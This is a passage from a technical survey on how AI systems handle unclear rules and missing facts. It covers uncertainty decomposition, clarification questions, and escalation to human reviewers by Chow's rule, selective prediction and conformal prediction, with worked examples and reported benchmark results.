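| | Rule settles the case | Rule does not settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is sure** | Decide, and check a sample of verdicts for confident mistakes. | Treat the case as unclear, although nothing in the model's confidence indicates this. |
| **Model is unsure** | Supply the missing knowledge, use a stronger model, or pass the case to someone who knows the rule. | Escalate to the rule owner, or make a provisional decision if little is at stake. |

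A confidence threshold won't catch cases where the rule is unclear but the model is confident. Suppose a shop escalates every verdict in which the model has less than 90% confidence. If the model is 99% confident that the tested headphones count as "unused", the case isn't escalated, and raising the threshold to 95% wouldn't change that. Better calibration may not help, because a calibrated model can still be certain about a case that people disagree on. Developers need another way to find these cases.

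If Dworkin or Capps is right, the right-hand column is nearly empty. A company can avoid that dispute by treating the rule as unsettled whenever a case is contested.

### Splitting the doubt in two

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has failed to learn, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much it learns. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives "What is 2+3?" as a question that is uncertain only for a model that can't add. "Who is the president of this country?" is uncertain even for an expert on politics, because it doesn't say which country. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clarification can remove aleatoric uncertainty when it comes from an ambiguous input, even though textbooks often call aleatoric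 uncertainty irreducible. For example, the council can clarify what it meant by "vehicle", which a model can't learn from more training.

An identity from information theory splits a model's doubt into two parts. If *X* is the case together with the rule, *Y* the verdict and *C* a reading of the rule, then

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = E[*H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*)] + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *X*)

The left side is the total entropy of the verdict, computed after averaging the verdict's probabilities over the possible readings. The first term on the right is the expected conditional entropy, the average doubt that remains once someone fixes the reading. The second is the mutual information between verdict and reading, the part of the doubt that comes from not knowing which reading to use.

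Suppose "vehicle" has two equally likely readings, "anything on wheels that carries people" and "anything with an engine". If a model knows what a bakfiets is, it gives a violation a probability of 0.95 on the first reading and 0.05 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. With either reading fixed, the entropy is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or 0.29 bits. The other 0.71 bits come from uncertainty about which reading applies.

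| | Violation on first reading | Violation on second reading | Total | Left once the reading is fixed | From the choice of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the word | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Model doesn't know the word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

The rule is equally unclear in the first two rows. The ignorant model gets a zero in the last column because it can't work out what follows from either reading. A low figure in that column can therefore mean that the rule is clear, or that the model knows too little for the readings to make a difference.

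### Why the labels can swap

The identity holds whatever *C* stands for. In deep ensembles, an older method, *C* is the model. Researchers train several copies of a network from different starting points and compare their answers. Disagreement between the copies reflects something training did not determine, so researchers label the mutual information epistemic and the remaining entropy aleatoric. If *C* is the reading and the model stays the same, the mutual information is aleatoric and the remaining entropy is epistemic.

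If the 0.95 and 0.05 had come from two models instead of two readings of the rule, the arithmetic would be the same, but the 0.71 bits would count as ignorance instead of unclearness in the rule. Each label is correct only if the two sources differ in nothing else, and two models may differ both in what they know and in how they tend to interpret rules.

### Varying the reading

Training many copies of an LLM costs too much, so Hou and colleagues vary the input instead. In their method, input clarification ensembling, a model writes several clarifications of a question, such as "'This country' refers to the US". The same model or another one then answers the question with each clarification attached, ten times for each in their experiments. They estimate ambiguity as the mutual information between the answers and the clarifications. The method can also be applied to one part of a prompt at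 a time. A moderation system could measure doubt about a rule's wording by clarifying only the rule, and doubt from missing facts by clarifying only the case description.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had labelled questions as ambiguous or not. Its AUROC was 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy, which was little better than guessing. On a set of ambiguous instructions, which resemble unclear rules more closely, the figures were 81.3% and 66.0%. When the researchers replaced the model's clarifications with the correct ones from the datasets, the method's scores rose to 89.8% and 96.7%, so much of the error came from the model's failure to generate the right clarifications.

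Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the answering model's ignorance distorts this estimate. They call the bakfiets problem suppression, where a model gives different readings the same answer because it doesn't know enough to answer them differently. The reverse is inflation, where a model gives different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing. In one test, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, the smaller models were up to 4.2 percentage points worse at detecting ambiguity than larger ones from the same family.

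They propose a method that leaves out the answers. It generates clarifications, merges those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the distinct readings are spread. Its best version had an average AUROC of 63.3% over three datasets, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers, and needed between a twenty-sixth and a quarter of the output. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, so old systems alone don't explain these modest scores.

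Scoring the readings without the answers would cause trouble for anyone applying a rule. It would flag a family car along with the bakfiets because "vehicle" has several readings, even though the car is a vehicle on all of them. Nahum and colleagues defend leaving out the answers for conversations, where a later question may depend on which reading the user had in mind. A park keeper only needs to know whether the readings lead to different verdicts. Merging the readings first and then getting a verdict under each distinct one would make more sense, and would still save many calls.

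### Feeding the model its own answers

In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used iterative prompting, which puts an earlier answer into the prompt and asks the question again. The idea is that a model that has learned that a question has two good answers will keep giving both in the same proportions, while a model that hasn't learned the answer will tend to copy the one in the prompt. The score is the mutual information between successive answers, which is zero if the earlier answer has no effect on the next one. If a model starts with yes or no equally often and always repeats the earlier answer, the score is 1 bit.

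Iterative prompting assumes that aleatoric uncertainty makes a model insensitive to context, as Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) note in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. This assumption looks doubtful for rules. A lawyer who knows that a clause has two readings may well change her verdict after seeing an earlier decision, for the sake of consistency. Iterative prompting would classify her as ignorant, even though she already knew both readings.

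### Uncertainty scores under ambiguity

In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues ask whether any of these scores reveals ignorance when a question has several correct answers. They compare the model's probabilities for the answers, *p*, with the correct distribution, *p\**. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two, which is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the entropy of *p\**, and the epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p\** to *p*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For an unclear rule, *p\** could be the share of competent readers who favour each verdict.

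If only one answer is correct, the epistemic part is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer. If the model splits its probability evenly between yes and no, the epistemic part is 1 bit whichever answer is correct, so high entropy guarantees ignorance. Low entropy is good evidence of knowledge but not proof, because a model can be confidently wrong, though an accurate model rarely is.

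The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several correct answers. If a model assigns equal probability to both answers about the bakfiets, its error is zero when competent readers are also evenly divided, but 1 bit when they all agree. Tomov and colleagues prove that distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the model's answer probabilities.

They then tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The table gives the range of scores across the models. The scores work like an AUROC for ranking questions by the model's epistemic error, so a random ranking would score 0.5. MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* contain questions with several correct answers.

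| Measure | TriviaQA (one correct answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small neural network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The proof is more secure than the experiment. Tomov and colleagues estimated *p\** from how often facts occur together in Wikipedia. By that estimate, a model asked to name one princess in *Frozen* should say "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%. A model that always says "Elsa" scores as badly mistaken, even though its answer is always correct. The researchers also set aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, and so left out many unclear rules.

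Goloburda and colleagues found a milder decline when they counted any acceptable answer as correct. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer, where the right response was to ask for clarification. They scored 16 methods on how well they ranked reliable responses above unreliable ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. Every method did worse on the questions with several answers, and on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions, than on the single-answer questions alone, but none fell to chance. Across five models, semantic entropy averaged 0.59 on the single-answer questions, 0.43 on those with several answers, and 0.44 on the mixture. Asking a model to state its confidence scored 0.61, 0.26 and 0.42.

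They also argue that a question with several acceptable answers needs a different response from a vague one, because any of those answers will do. Some rules also allow several acceptable choices. An order to take any five men on patrol leaves a real choice, but there is no reason to ask the officer who gave it which five to take.

Because uncertainty scores predict mistakes poorly on ambiguous questions, Staliūnaitė and colleagues give the error predictor a separate label for ambiguity. This improved some scores by more than 10 points on a similar scale. But a system needs a way to get that label, and the usual uncertainty scores are a poor source. On AmbigQA with a small Llama model, semantic entropy and iterative prompting each separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.73, so the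 activations contained some information about ambiguity that was missing from its answers. On the two other datasets, the best such classifiers reached only 0.60 and 0.56.

### What a panel's entropy measures

He et al. say that the entropy of their panel's verdicts approximates the aleatoric uncertainty of a rule as applied to a given scenario. Their formula counts one verdict per interpreter, so it can't measure how unsure each interpreter is. It treats all of the entropy as the result of differences between interpreters, and the meaning of that entropy depends on how the interpreters differ.

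Their panel of five models keeps the rule fixed and varies the model, as a deep ensemble does. Disagreement of this kind is usually labelled epistemic, which is the opposite of what they claim. They treat the models as reasonable interpreters that favour different readings. This is probably partly true, since some models leaned further towards broad readings than others, but the models may also differ in knowledge and in how well they follow a prompt.

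The panel of twelve interpretive strategies comes closer to the claim because it keeps one model and varies the reading. But its entropy measures total doubt, including doubt that doesn't come from the strategies. If the model has never heard of a bakfiets and picks a verdict at random under every strategy, the twelve verdicts will still have an entropy of about 0.94 bits on average. A developer could correct for this by asking for several verdicts under each strategy and subtracting the average entropy within strategies from the total. With ten verdicts per strategy, that would take 120 calls for each case.

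### Checks on a doubtful verdict

A cheaper way to diagnose a doubtful verdict is to change one thing and see whether the doubt disappears.

The first test is to give the model the definitions, guidance and past decisions that a trained reviewer would have. If the model becomes confident about cargo bicycles after seeing an earlier ruling that admitted them, the rule was already settled and the model didn't know it. But a model might also become more confident whenever the prompt contains something that looks authoritative. Giving it an irrelevant ruling of similar length instead shows how much of the change comes from that effect.

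Another check is to give the same file to a stronger model. If it gives a firm verdict, that suggests the weaker model was ignorant, but the stronger model may just pick the same reading of an unclear rule every time. The stronger model should therefore have to cite the words or the ruling that settle the case, and someone who knows the rule should check the citation. If it can cite only the word "vehicle", the case is probably still unclear.

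The most informative check is to rewrite the clause in two opposite ways, such as "no vehicles, including bicycles" and "no motor vehicles". If the model is confident both times but gives opposite verdicts, its doubt was about what the rule meant. If it is uncertain both times, it lacks a fact or can't apply the rule. This is clarification ensembling with handwritten clarifications. Hou and colleagues' results suggest these should work better than clarifications a model generates.

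A single rewrite is much weaker evidence. He et al. had a model reword five principles on which the twelve strategies often disagreed. For every principle, average entropy on 5,000 conversations fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 bits to below 0.10. But one rewrite changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery into a duty not to "promote or condone" them. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the new duty, but it is less clear whether it satisfies the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, any rewrite that lets nearly everything pass will remove disagreement, whether or not it matches what the rule owner intended.

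All these checks start from a verdict that looks doubtful, so they miss confident verdicts that rest on an unsettled rule. To find those, a developer can apply the two opposite rewrites to a random sample of confident verdicts. If 5% of confident verdicts rest on an unsettled rule, a sample of 200 will contain about ten. A person still has to judge whether the original wording allows both rewrites, because a rewrite can flip a verdict even when the wording doesn't allow it. For example, a clause that bans only lorries would also flip the verdict on the family car.

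## When should the system ask a question before applying the rule?

Some cases are unclear only because a fact is missing. If the system can ask the person it is dealing with, it may be able to decide a case that it would otherwise have to guess at or escalate to a human. But that person can answer only some kinds of questions, and each question takes time and patience.

### Questions of fact and questions of meaning

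*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim for unemployment benefits in Colorado. An employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour because of its budget, and she quit within a week. Similar jobs nearby paid $32 to $38. Under the state's guidance, she qualifies only if the cut was "unreasonable" and she objected to it. The official deciding the claim should consider, among other things, the employer's finances, whether the cut applied to everyone in the same kind of job, and whether those workers accepted it.

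The file does not record whether she objected or whether her colleagues' pay fell too. These are questions of fact, which she or the employer can answer. Suppose she objected in writing, the employer was nearly insolvent and cut everyone's pay, and half her colleagues accepted. Officials could still disagree about whether a 29% cut is unreasonable in those circumstances. This is a question of meaning, which the claimant cannot settle, so it has to go to the agency.

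The system should usually ask about the facts first, because the answers may make it unnecessary to decide what the rule means. If she never objected, she doesn't qualify, whatever "unreasonable" means.

### Finding the missing condition

*Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo et al., 2018) began research on this task by introducing the ShARC dataset. In its main example, someone working for a Canadian employer asks whether to carry on paying UK National Insurance, a social security contribution. Under the rule, people who work for an employer outside the European Economic Area keep paying for their first 52 weeks abroad. The system has to know that Canada is outside the area, notice that the user hasn't said how long they have been abroad, and ask them.

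At each turn, the system receives the rule, the user's question, a description of the user's circumstances and any earlier questions and answers. It must answer yes or no, classify the rule as irrelevant, or ask a follow-up question. For each of 948 rules from government documents, annotators wrote a question too vague to answer directly. Other annotators then asked follow-up questions, which a program answered yes or no at random, because people might have favoured "yes". Further annotators filled in the branches of each conversation that the random answers had missed. The resulting trees of possible conversations, combined with descriptions of users, gave 32,436 examples.

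In a small demonstration, people who only answered follow-up questions were more than twice as fast as people who read the rule themselves, and reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68%. An idealised system asked the questions, so the results show what good questions could achieve rather than what models could do in 2018.

Saeidi and colleagues' best model chose the right response for 61.9% of the test examples. *E3* (2019) extracted a rule's conditions, checked which ones the conversation had settled and asked about the others. It scored about 68%. *Explicit Alignment and Many-to-many Entailment Based Reasoning for Conversational Machine Reading* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reached 77.9% by matching each condition to the user's statements about it. GPT-3.5, which Luo, Tian and colleagues did not train on ShARC, scored at most 41.1% on a separate set of examples.

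In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B rewrite each rule as yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each condition is false, "maybe" or true, ranked from lowest to highest. "And" takes the lowest value among its conditions, and "or" takes the highest. If the whole formula is "maybe", the system asks about a condition that is still open. In the Colorado case, "she objected" being false makes the whole formula false, even if "the cut was unreasonable" is still "maybe".

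This logic treats a missing fact and an unclear word alike. If the system asked the user about every "maybe", it would ask the claimant whether her pay cut was unreasonable, so it also needs a record of who can answer each question.

Erwin and colleagues' system scored 70.2% on the test set, although it learned to write the formulas from only 20 examples. When they inspected 160 of its errors on other ShARC examples, they judged that 36% were borderline and could count as correct. ShARC's scoring penalises some sensible questions. For instance, one rule exempts goods sold to charity from tax. The official answers often assumed that the user was selling to a charity, so the system lost marks for asking whether they were.

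*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder version in which a simulated household wants to know which of several New York City benefits it can get. The paper's system, ProADA, turns each benefit's rule into a short computer program and runs it with no information about the household. When the program needs a missing fact, ProADA asks for it and runs the program again. It skips questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant, because the program never reaches them.

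ProADA had an F1 score of 55.6, compared with 35.7 for GPT-4o prompted to reason before each step. Both asked a similar number of questions. Without ProADA's programs, models often stopped before they had all the facts or repeated themselves. They also asked narrow questions, such as whether annual income was below $69,900, when asking for the amount would have helped with other benefits too. Toles and colleagues had removed ambiguous phrases like "may be eligible", so their test provides little evidence about unclear rules.

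### What a question is worth

An open condition isn't always worth asking about. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. They count three drawbacks: the interruption, the delay, and the trust a system loses by asking too much. They leave the full calculation to future work. Decision theory has a standard one, and in 2018 Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III used a version of it to rank clarification questions.

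The method is to list the possible answers, find the best verdict under each, and compare the expected loss with that of deciding now:

value of the question = minᵥ E[*L*(*v*)] − Σₐ *P*(*a*) minᵥ E[*L*(*v*) | *a*]

Here *L*(*v*) is the loss from verdict *v*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*. The system should ask if the value is greater than the loss that asking itself causes.

Suppose that in the Colorado case a wrongful refusal loses 100 points, a wrongful payment loses 60, and the model estimates a 60% chance that the claimant is entitled. The expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60 for refusing and 0.4 × 60 = 24 for paying, so without more information the model should pay. The table uses invented probabilities to show what two questions would add.

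| Question | Answer | Chance of answer | Chance she is entitled | Best verdict | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | Pay | 24 |
| Did you object? | Yes | 75% | 80% | Pay | 12 |
| | No | 25% | 0% | Refuse | 0 |
| Did your colleagues accept the cut? | Yes | 50% | 50% | Pay | 30 |
| | No | 50% | 70% | Pay | 18 |

Asking whether she objected lowers the expected loss from 24 to 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 0 = 9, so the question is worth 15 points. The model should ask if doing so adds 5 points of loss, but not if the delay would add 20. Asking about her colleagues is worth nothing, because although her answer would change the model's estimate of her chances, the best verdict would be to pay either way and the expected loss would stay at 24.

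People sometimes give false answers, which makes asking less valuable. If a third of claimants who didn't object say they did, asking is worth 10 points instead of 15.

The same calculation applies to a question about what the rule means. Once the claimant has truthfully said that she objected, an expected loss of 12 points remains, because the agency might not consider the cut unreasonable. A ruling from the agency would remove that loss. If the staff time and delay count as a loss of 30 points, a ruling isn't worth requesting for a single claim. But a ruling, unlike her answer about objecting, can help with other claims too. If the agency expects ten similar claims and the ruling would settle all of them, it is worth 120 points.

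### Questions that would change a moral judgment

These calculations depend on the model's predictions of what people will answer and how each answer would affect the verdict. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to make such predictions about moral judgments. They built it around Delphi, a model that classifies everyday actions as good, OK or bad. Offering someone a cup of coffee is usually fine, but offering it to a toddler is not, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a more useful question than "When did you offer it?"

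During training, one model writes a question and another generates two answers, one that supports Delphi's original judgment of the action and one that weakens it. Delphi then judges the action again with each answer added. The question's reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Delphi's two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more.

Pyatkin and colleagues asked human raters whether they could think of both a supporting and a weakening answer to each question. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44, compared with 0.37 for a system that always asked a "why" question and between 0.30 and 0.35 for four other methods.

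The reward leaves out the burden of asking and the probability of each answer, which are both part of the value calculation. A question can therefore get a high reward because of an answer that hardly anyone would give. Delphi's judgments are also an imperfect guide. One of the other methods generated several questions and kept the one with the largest divergence. Its imagined answers reversed Delphi's judgment 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but human raters gave it only 0.35. Pyatkin and colleagues take this as a sign that Delphi's probabilities are not always well calibrated.

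### Deciding without enough evidence

A system can't judge the value of a question if it doesn't notice that a fact is missing. Afane and colleagues tested this with 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment rules and deliberately left essential facts out of 56% of them. They gave every model the relevant law and the state's guidance for its officials. The table shows how often each system reached the right verdict on complete cases and how often it correctly withheld one on incomplete cases.

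| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, better instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, better instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, better instructions | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

Sonnet 4.5 with basic instructions rejected the claim in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. But the basic instructions were to "provide clear determination" and didn't mention that the models could find the evidence inconclusive, so some of the failures may have come from following instructions. When instructed to withhold a verdict if critical information was missing, all three retested models did so more often, though GPT-5.2 then got many complete cases wrong.

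SPEC, the researchers' own method, divides the work among three model agents. One lists what the law requires, another checks each requirement against the file, and the third reviews the result. If an essential fact is missing, SPEC withholds the verdict and names the fact so that an official can ask about it. When one agent did all three jobs, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75%.

The researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts. They acknowledge that real files may also contain conflicting accounts or facts of disputed relevance. Citing a study in which Colorado's officials sought more facts in 87% of claims, they conclude that SPEC's advantage would probably be larger in practice. That follows for most of the systems they compared with SPEC, but not for GPT-5.2 with better instructions. If 87% of claims were incomplete, GPT-5.2 would be right about 87% of the time (0.87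 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.68), only 2 points behind SPEC, compared with 9 in the experiment.

### How often agents ask

Recent experiments have measured how often AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, ask questions when a user's instructions are incomplete. In these tests, the agent can ask the user, who set the task and can say what the instructions mean, whereas an agent handling a benefits claim would have to choose whom to ask.

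Asking questions can greatly improve an agent's success rate. Pu and colleagues removed two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete. The model then succeeded on 38.7% of them, where success meant that at least one of three attempts worked, and on 80.6% when it could question a simulated user. Pu and colleagues also found that agents often made a confident wrong assumption when a detail was replaced with vague words such as "the file", whereas deleting the detail might make the gap easier to notice. This fits the suspicion that models overlook undefined terms more easily than missing facts, though the comparison used only Gemini 3 Flash.

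Models differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which covers 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. But Sonnet completed 11% of its sessions successfully and GPT-5.2 only 3%. Timing may also matter, since questions about a task's goal were most valuable about a tenth of the way through, while GPT-5.2 and Sonnet on average first asked near the middle.

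Newer models still fail to ask many useful questions and ask many needless ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement. The simulated users also gave answers that contradicted the task 9% of the time.

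Asking few questions isn't always a fault. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people rarely ask when wording is ambiguous, and that speakers often seem to leave it ambiguous on purpose to keep the conversation efficient. People more often act first and then ask whether they did the right thing. Acting first works for a task like moving an object, but less well for a decision like refusing somebody's benefits.

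Training can make agents ask more often, but an agent that asks often may also ask needlessly. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions on 85.6% of incomplete instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, complete and incomplete. Because this overall rate is lower than its rate on incomplete instructions, it must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of complete ones.

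## How can a system choose which cases to hand over, and with what guarantees?

Some verdicts will still be doubtful after any number of questions from a model, and someone has to decide which of them go to a person. The simplest approach compares the harm of a mistake with the burden of escalating.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) worked out the best design for a machine that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones instead of identifying them. He gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the policy with the lowest expected loss.

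The same reasoning applies to escalation. Suppose an error costs *E*, passing a case to a person costs *H*, and the person always gets it right. If the model's preferred verdict has a probability *p* of being right, deciding costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average and escalating costs *H*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*p* < 1 − *H*/*E*

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. If it is less than twice as bad, a model choosing between two verdicts should never escalate, because the threshold is below 50% and the more likely verdict always has a probability of at least 50%.

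The model doesn't need exact probabilities far from the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%. But a model that is right only 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90% will keep cases it should escalate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each verdict.

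The threshold should also differ between verdicts when one mistake is worse than the other. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) gives a content moderation example with penalties of 5 points for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing an acceptable one, and 0.5 for human review.

| Probability that the comment is toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of review | Cheapest |
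|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Leave up |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.5 | Review |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | Remove or review |
| 80% | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.5 | Remove |

At these costs, review has the lowest expected cost when the probability is between 10% and 50%. At 50%, where the model is most uncertain, reviewing a comment and removing it have the same expected cost.

### Risk and coverage

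Often nobody can quantify the harm an error would cause. Selective prediction avoids the need to do so by showing the full trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a developer ranks 1,000 cases with known answers by the model's confidence. If the model decides only the 200 it is most confident about and gets 2 wrong, coverage is 20% and risk is 1%. If it decides 600 and gets 30 wrong, coverage is 60% and risk is 5%. If it decides all 1,000 and gets 150 wrong, coverage is 100% and risk is 15%. Plotting these points gives a risk–coverage curve, and the platform can pick a point on it. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the curve would be flat at about 15%.

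The curve depends only on how the cases rank by confidence. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024), a study of court cases, explains that calibration adjusts a model's overall level of confidence, while selective prediction uses its relative confidence in different cases. If a model halved all its confidence scores, the curve would stay the same, but Chow's 75% threshold would no longer work.

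Ranking cases in an order that works well for reducing costs may be a poor way to find contested ones. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of people who had called it toxic. The model's lack of confidence was no better than guessing at identifying the quarter of comments that divided people most (AUROC 0.46). Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and averaged its uncertainty across the answers, which raised the AUROC to 0.75.

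The results reversed when the goal was to reduce costs. Yadav measured the area under a curve of cost against coverage, where lower is better. Escalating the comments the model was least confident about scored 0.504, compared with 0.542 for the six-question measure, 0.546 for a random order and 0.417 for a perfect one. Finding the most contested comments saved so little because, as the table above shows, review costs as much as removal when people split evenly over a comment.

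Yadav found that the model's confidence did well partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, only about 24% of people considered it toxic. That is near 17%, the point above which removing a comment has a lower expected loss than leaving it up. Yadav therefore recommends correcting the probabilities and escalating the cases with the highest expected loss. The six-question measure also failed to find contested comments in a hate speech dataset from another platform, where its AUROC was 0.52.

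Under these costs, a platform that automatically removes an evenly divided comment loses only the removal cost. A platform that wants a person to make such value judgements, or expects a ruling to settle later cases, should count that as a benefit of escalating. Doing so might change the best order.

### When the reviewer may be wrong

Chow's rule, as derived above, assumes that the person never makes a mistake. If the reviewer has a probability *h* of getting this case wrong, escalating costs *H* + *hE*, and the threshold becomes

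*p* < 1 − *H*/*E* − *h*

If an error is four times as bad as an escalation and the human reviewer is never wrong, the model should decide a case itself only when it is at least 75% confident in its verdict. This threshold falls to 65% if the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and to 45% if the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time. At 45%, the model should keep every case with two possible verdicts, because the more likely verdict always has a probability of at least 50%.

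Reviewers also find some cases harder than others. A moderator may recognise threats very well but miss slang that the model classifies correctly. Learning to defer trains the escalation rule on records of which cases the model and the person each got right, so that each case goes to whichever is likely to do better, after accounting for the cost of human review. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that some deferral rules are equivalent to forms of Chow's rule.

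This training needs correct answers to score the reviewer against, which a contested case may not have. If the records treat the majority's verdict as correct, a reviewer who consistently holds a reasonable minority view will look unreliable, and the system will learn not to send her those cases. Besides accuracy, authority can be a reason to escalate. A council has the authority to settle whether drones count as vehicles, even if it is no better than the model at predicting what most people would say.

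### Split conformal prediction

Chow's rule and the risk–coverage curve say nothing about how far results on past cases will hold for new ones. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee about this without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. For a rule that permits or prohibits things, with a 10% error target, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 cases that the model did not see in training and whose correct verdicts are known. These are the calibration cases.
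2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct verdict. A high score means that the correct verdict surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new case, score "permitted" and "prohibited" in the same way, and keep each verdict whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
5. If one verdict remains, apply it. If both remain, escalate the case.

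Suppose the cut-off is 0.70. A verdict then stays in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 30%.

| Probability of "permitted" | Score for "permitted" | Score for "prohibited" | Verdicts kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | Permitted | Decide |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Both | Escalate |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Prohibited | Decide |

If the model is accurate and confident, the cut-off may be much lower, say 0.40. The system would then keep neither verdict for a case at 55%, because both scores exceed the cut-off, and the set would be empty. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) adds the likelier verdict to an empty set, so the system decides the case. A cautious system would escalate it, since the model is less sure than usual.

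The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its correct verdict is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest (slightly more with ties), in which case the set contains the correct verdict. The guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but a poor model will produce more sets with both verdicts and so escalate more cases.

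### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over new cases and over possible sets of calibration cases. It is not guaranteed for each case or each kind of case. If 95% of enquiries are about bicycles and 5% about drones, the system could be wrong about every drone enquiry and still meet the target.

Coverage, the share of cases in which the system's set of possible verdicts contains the correct one, can be high even when many of its definite verdicts are wrong. A set with both verdicts always contains the correct one, so every escalation counts as a success. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes coverage from control of the error rate among the answers a system gives. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), coverage was close to the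 90% target, but 72.7% of the sets contained both outcomes. All the misses, about 10% of cases, must have been among the other 27.3%, so more than a third of the definite predictions were wrong.

Saka's results show the same problem in law. The task was to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. Under a standard conformal method with a 95% target, the system decided 29% of the cases and got 14% of those wrong. Those errors made up 3.8% of all cases, so the system met its target. It sent the other 71% of cases to people and caught 72% of its errors that way, which is hardly better than choosing the same number of cases at random.

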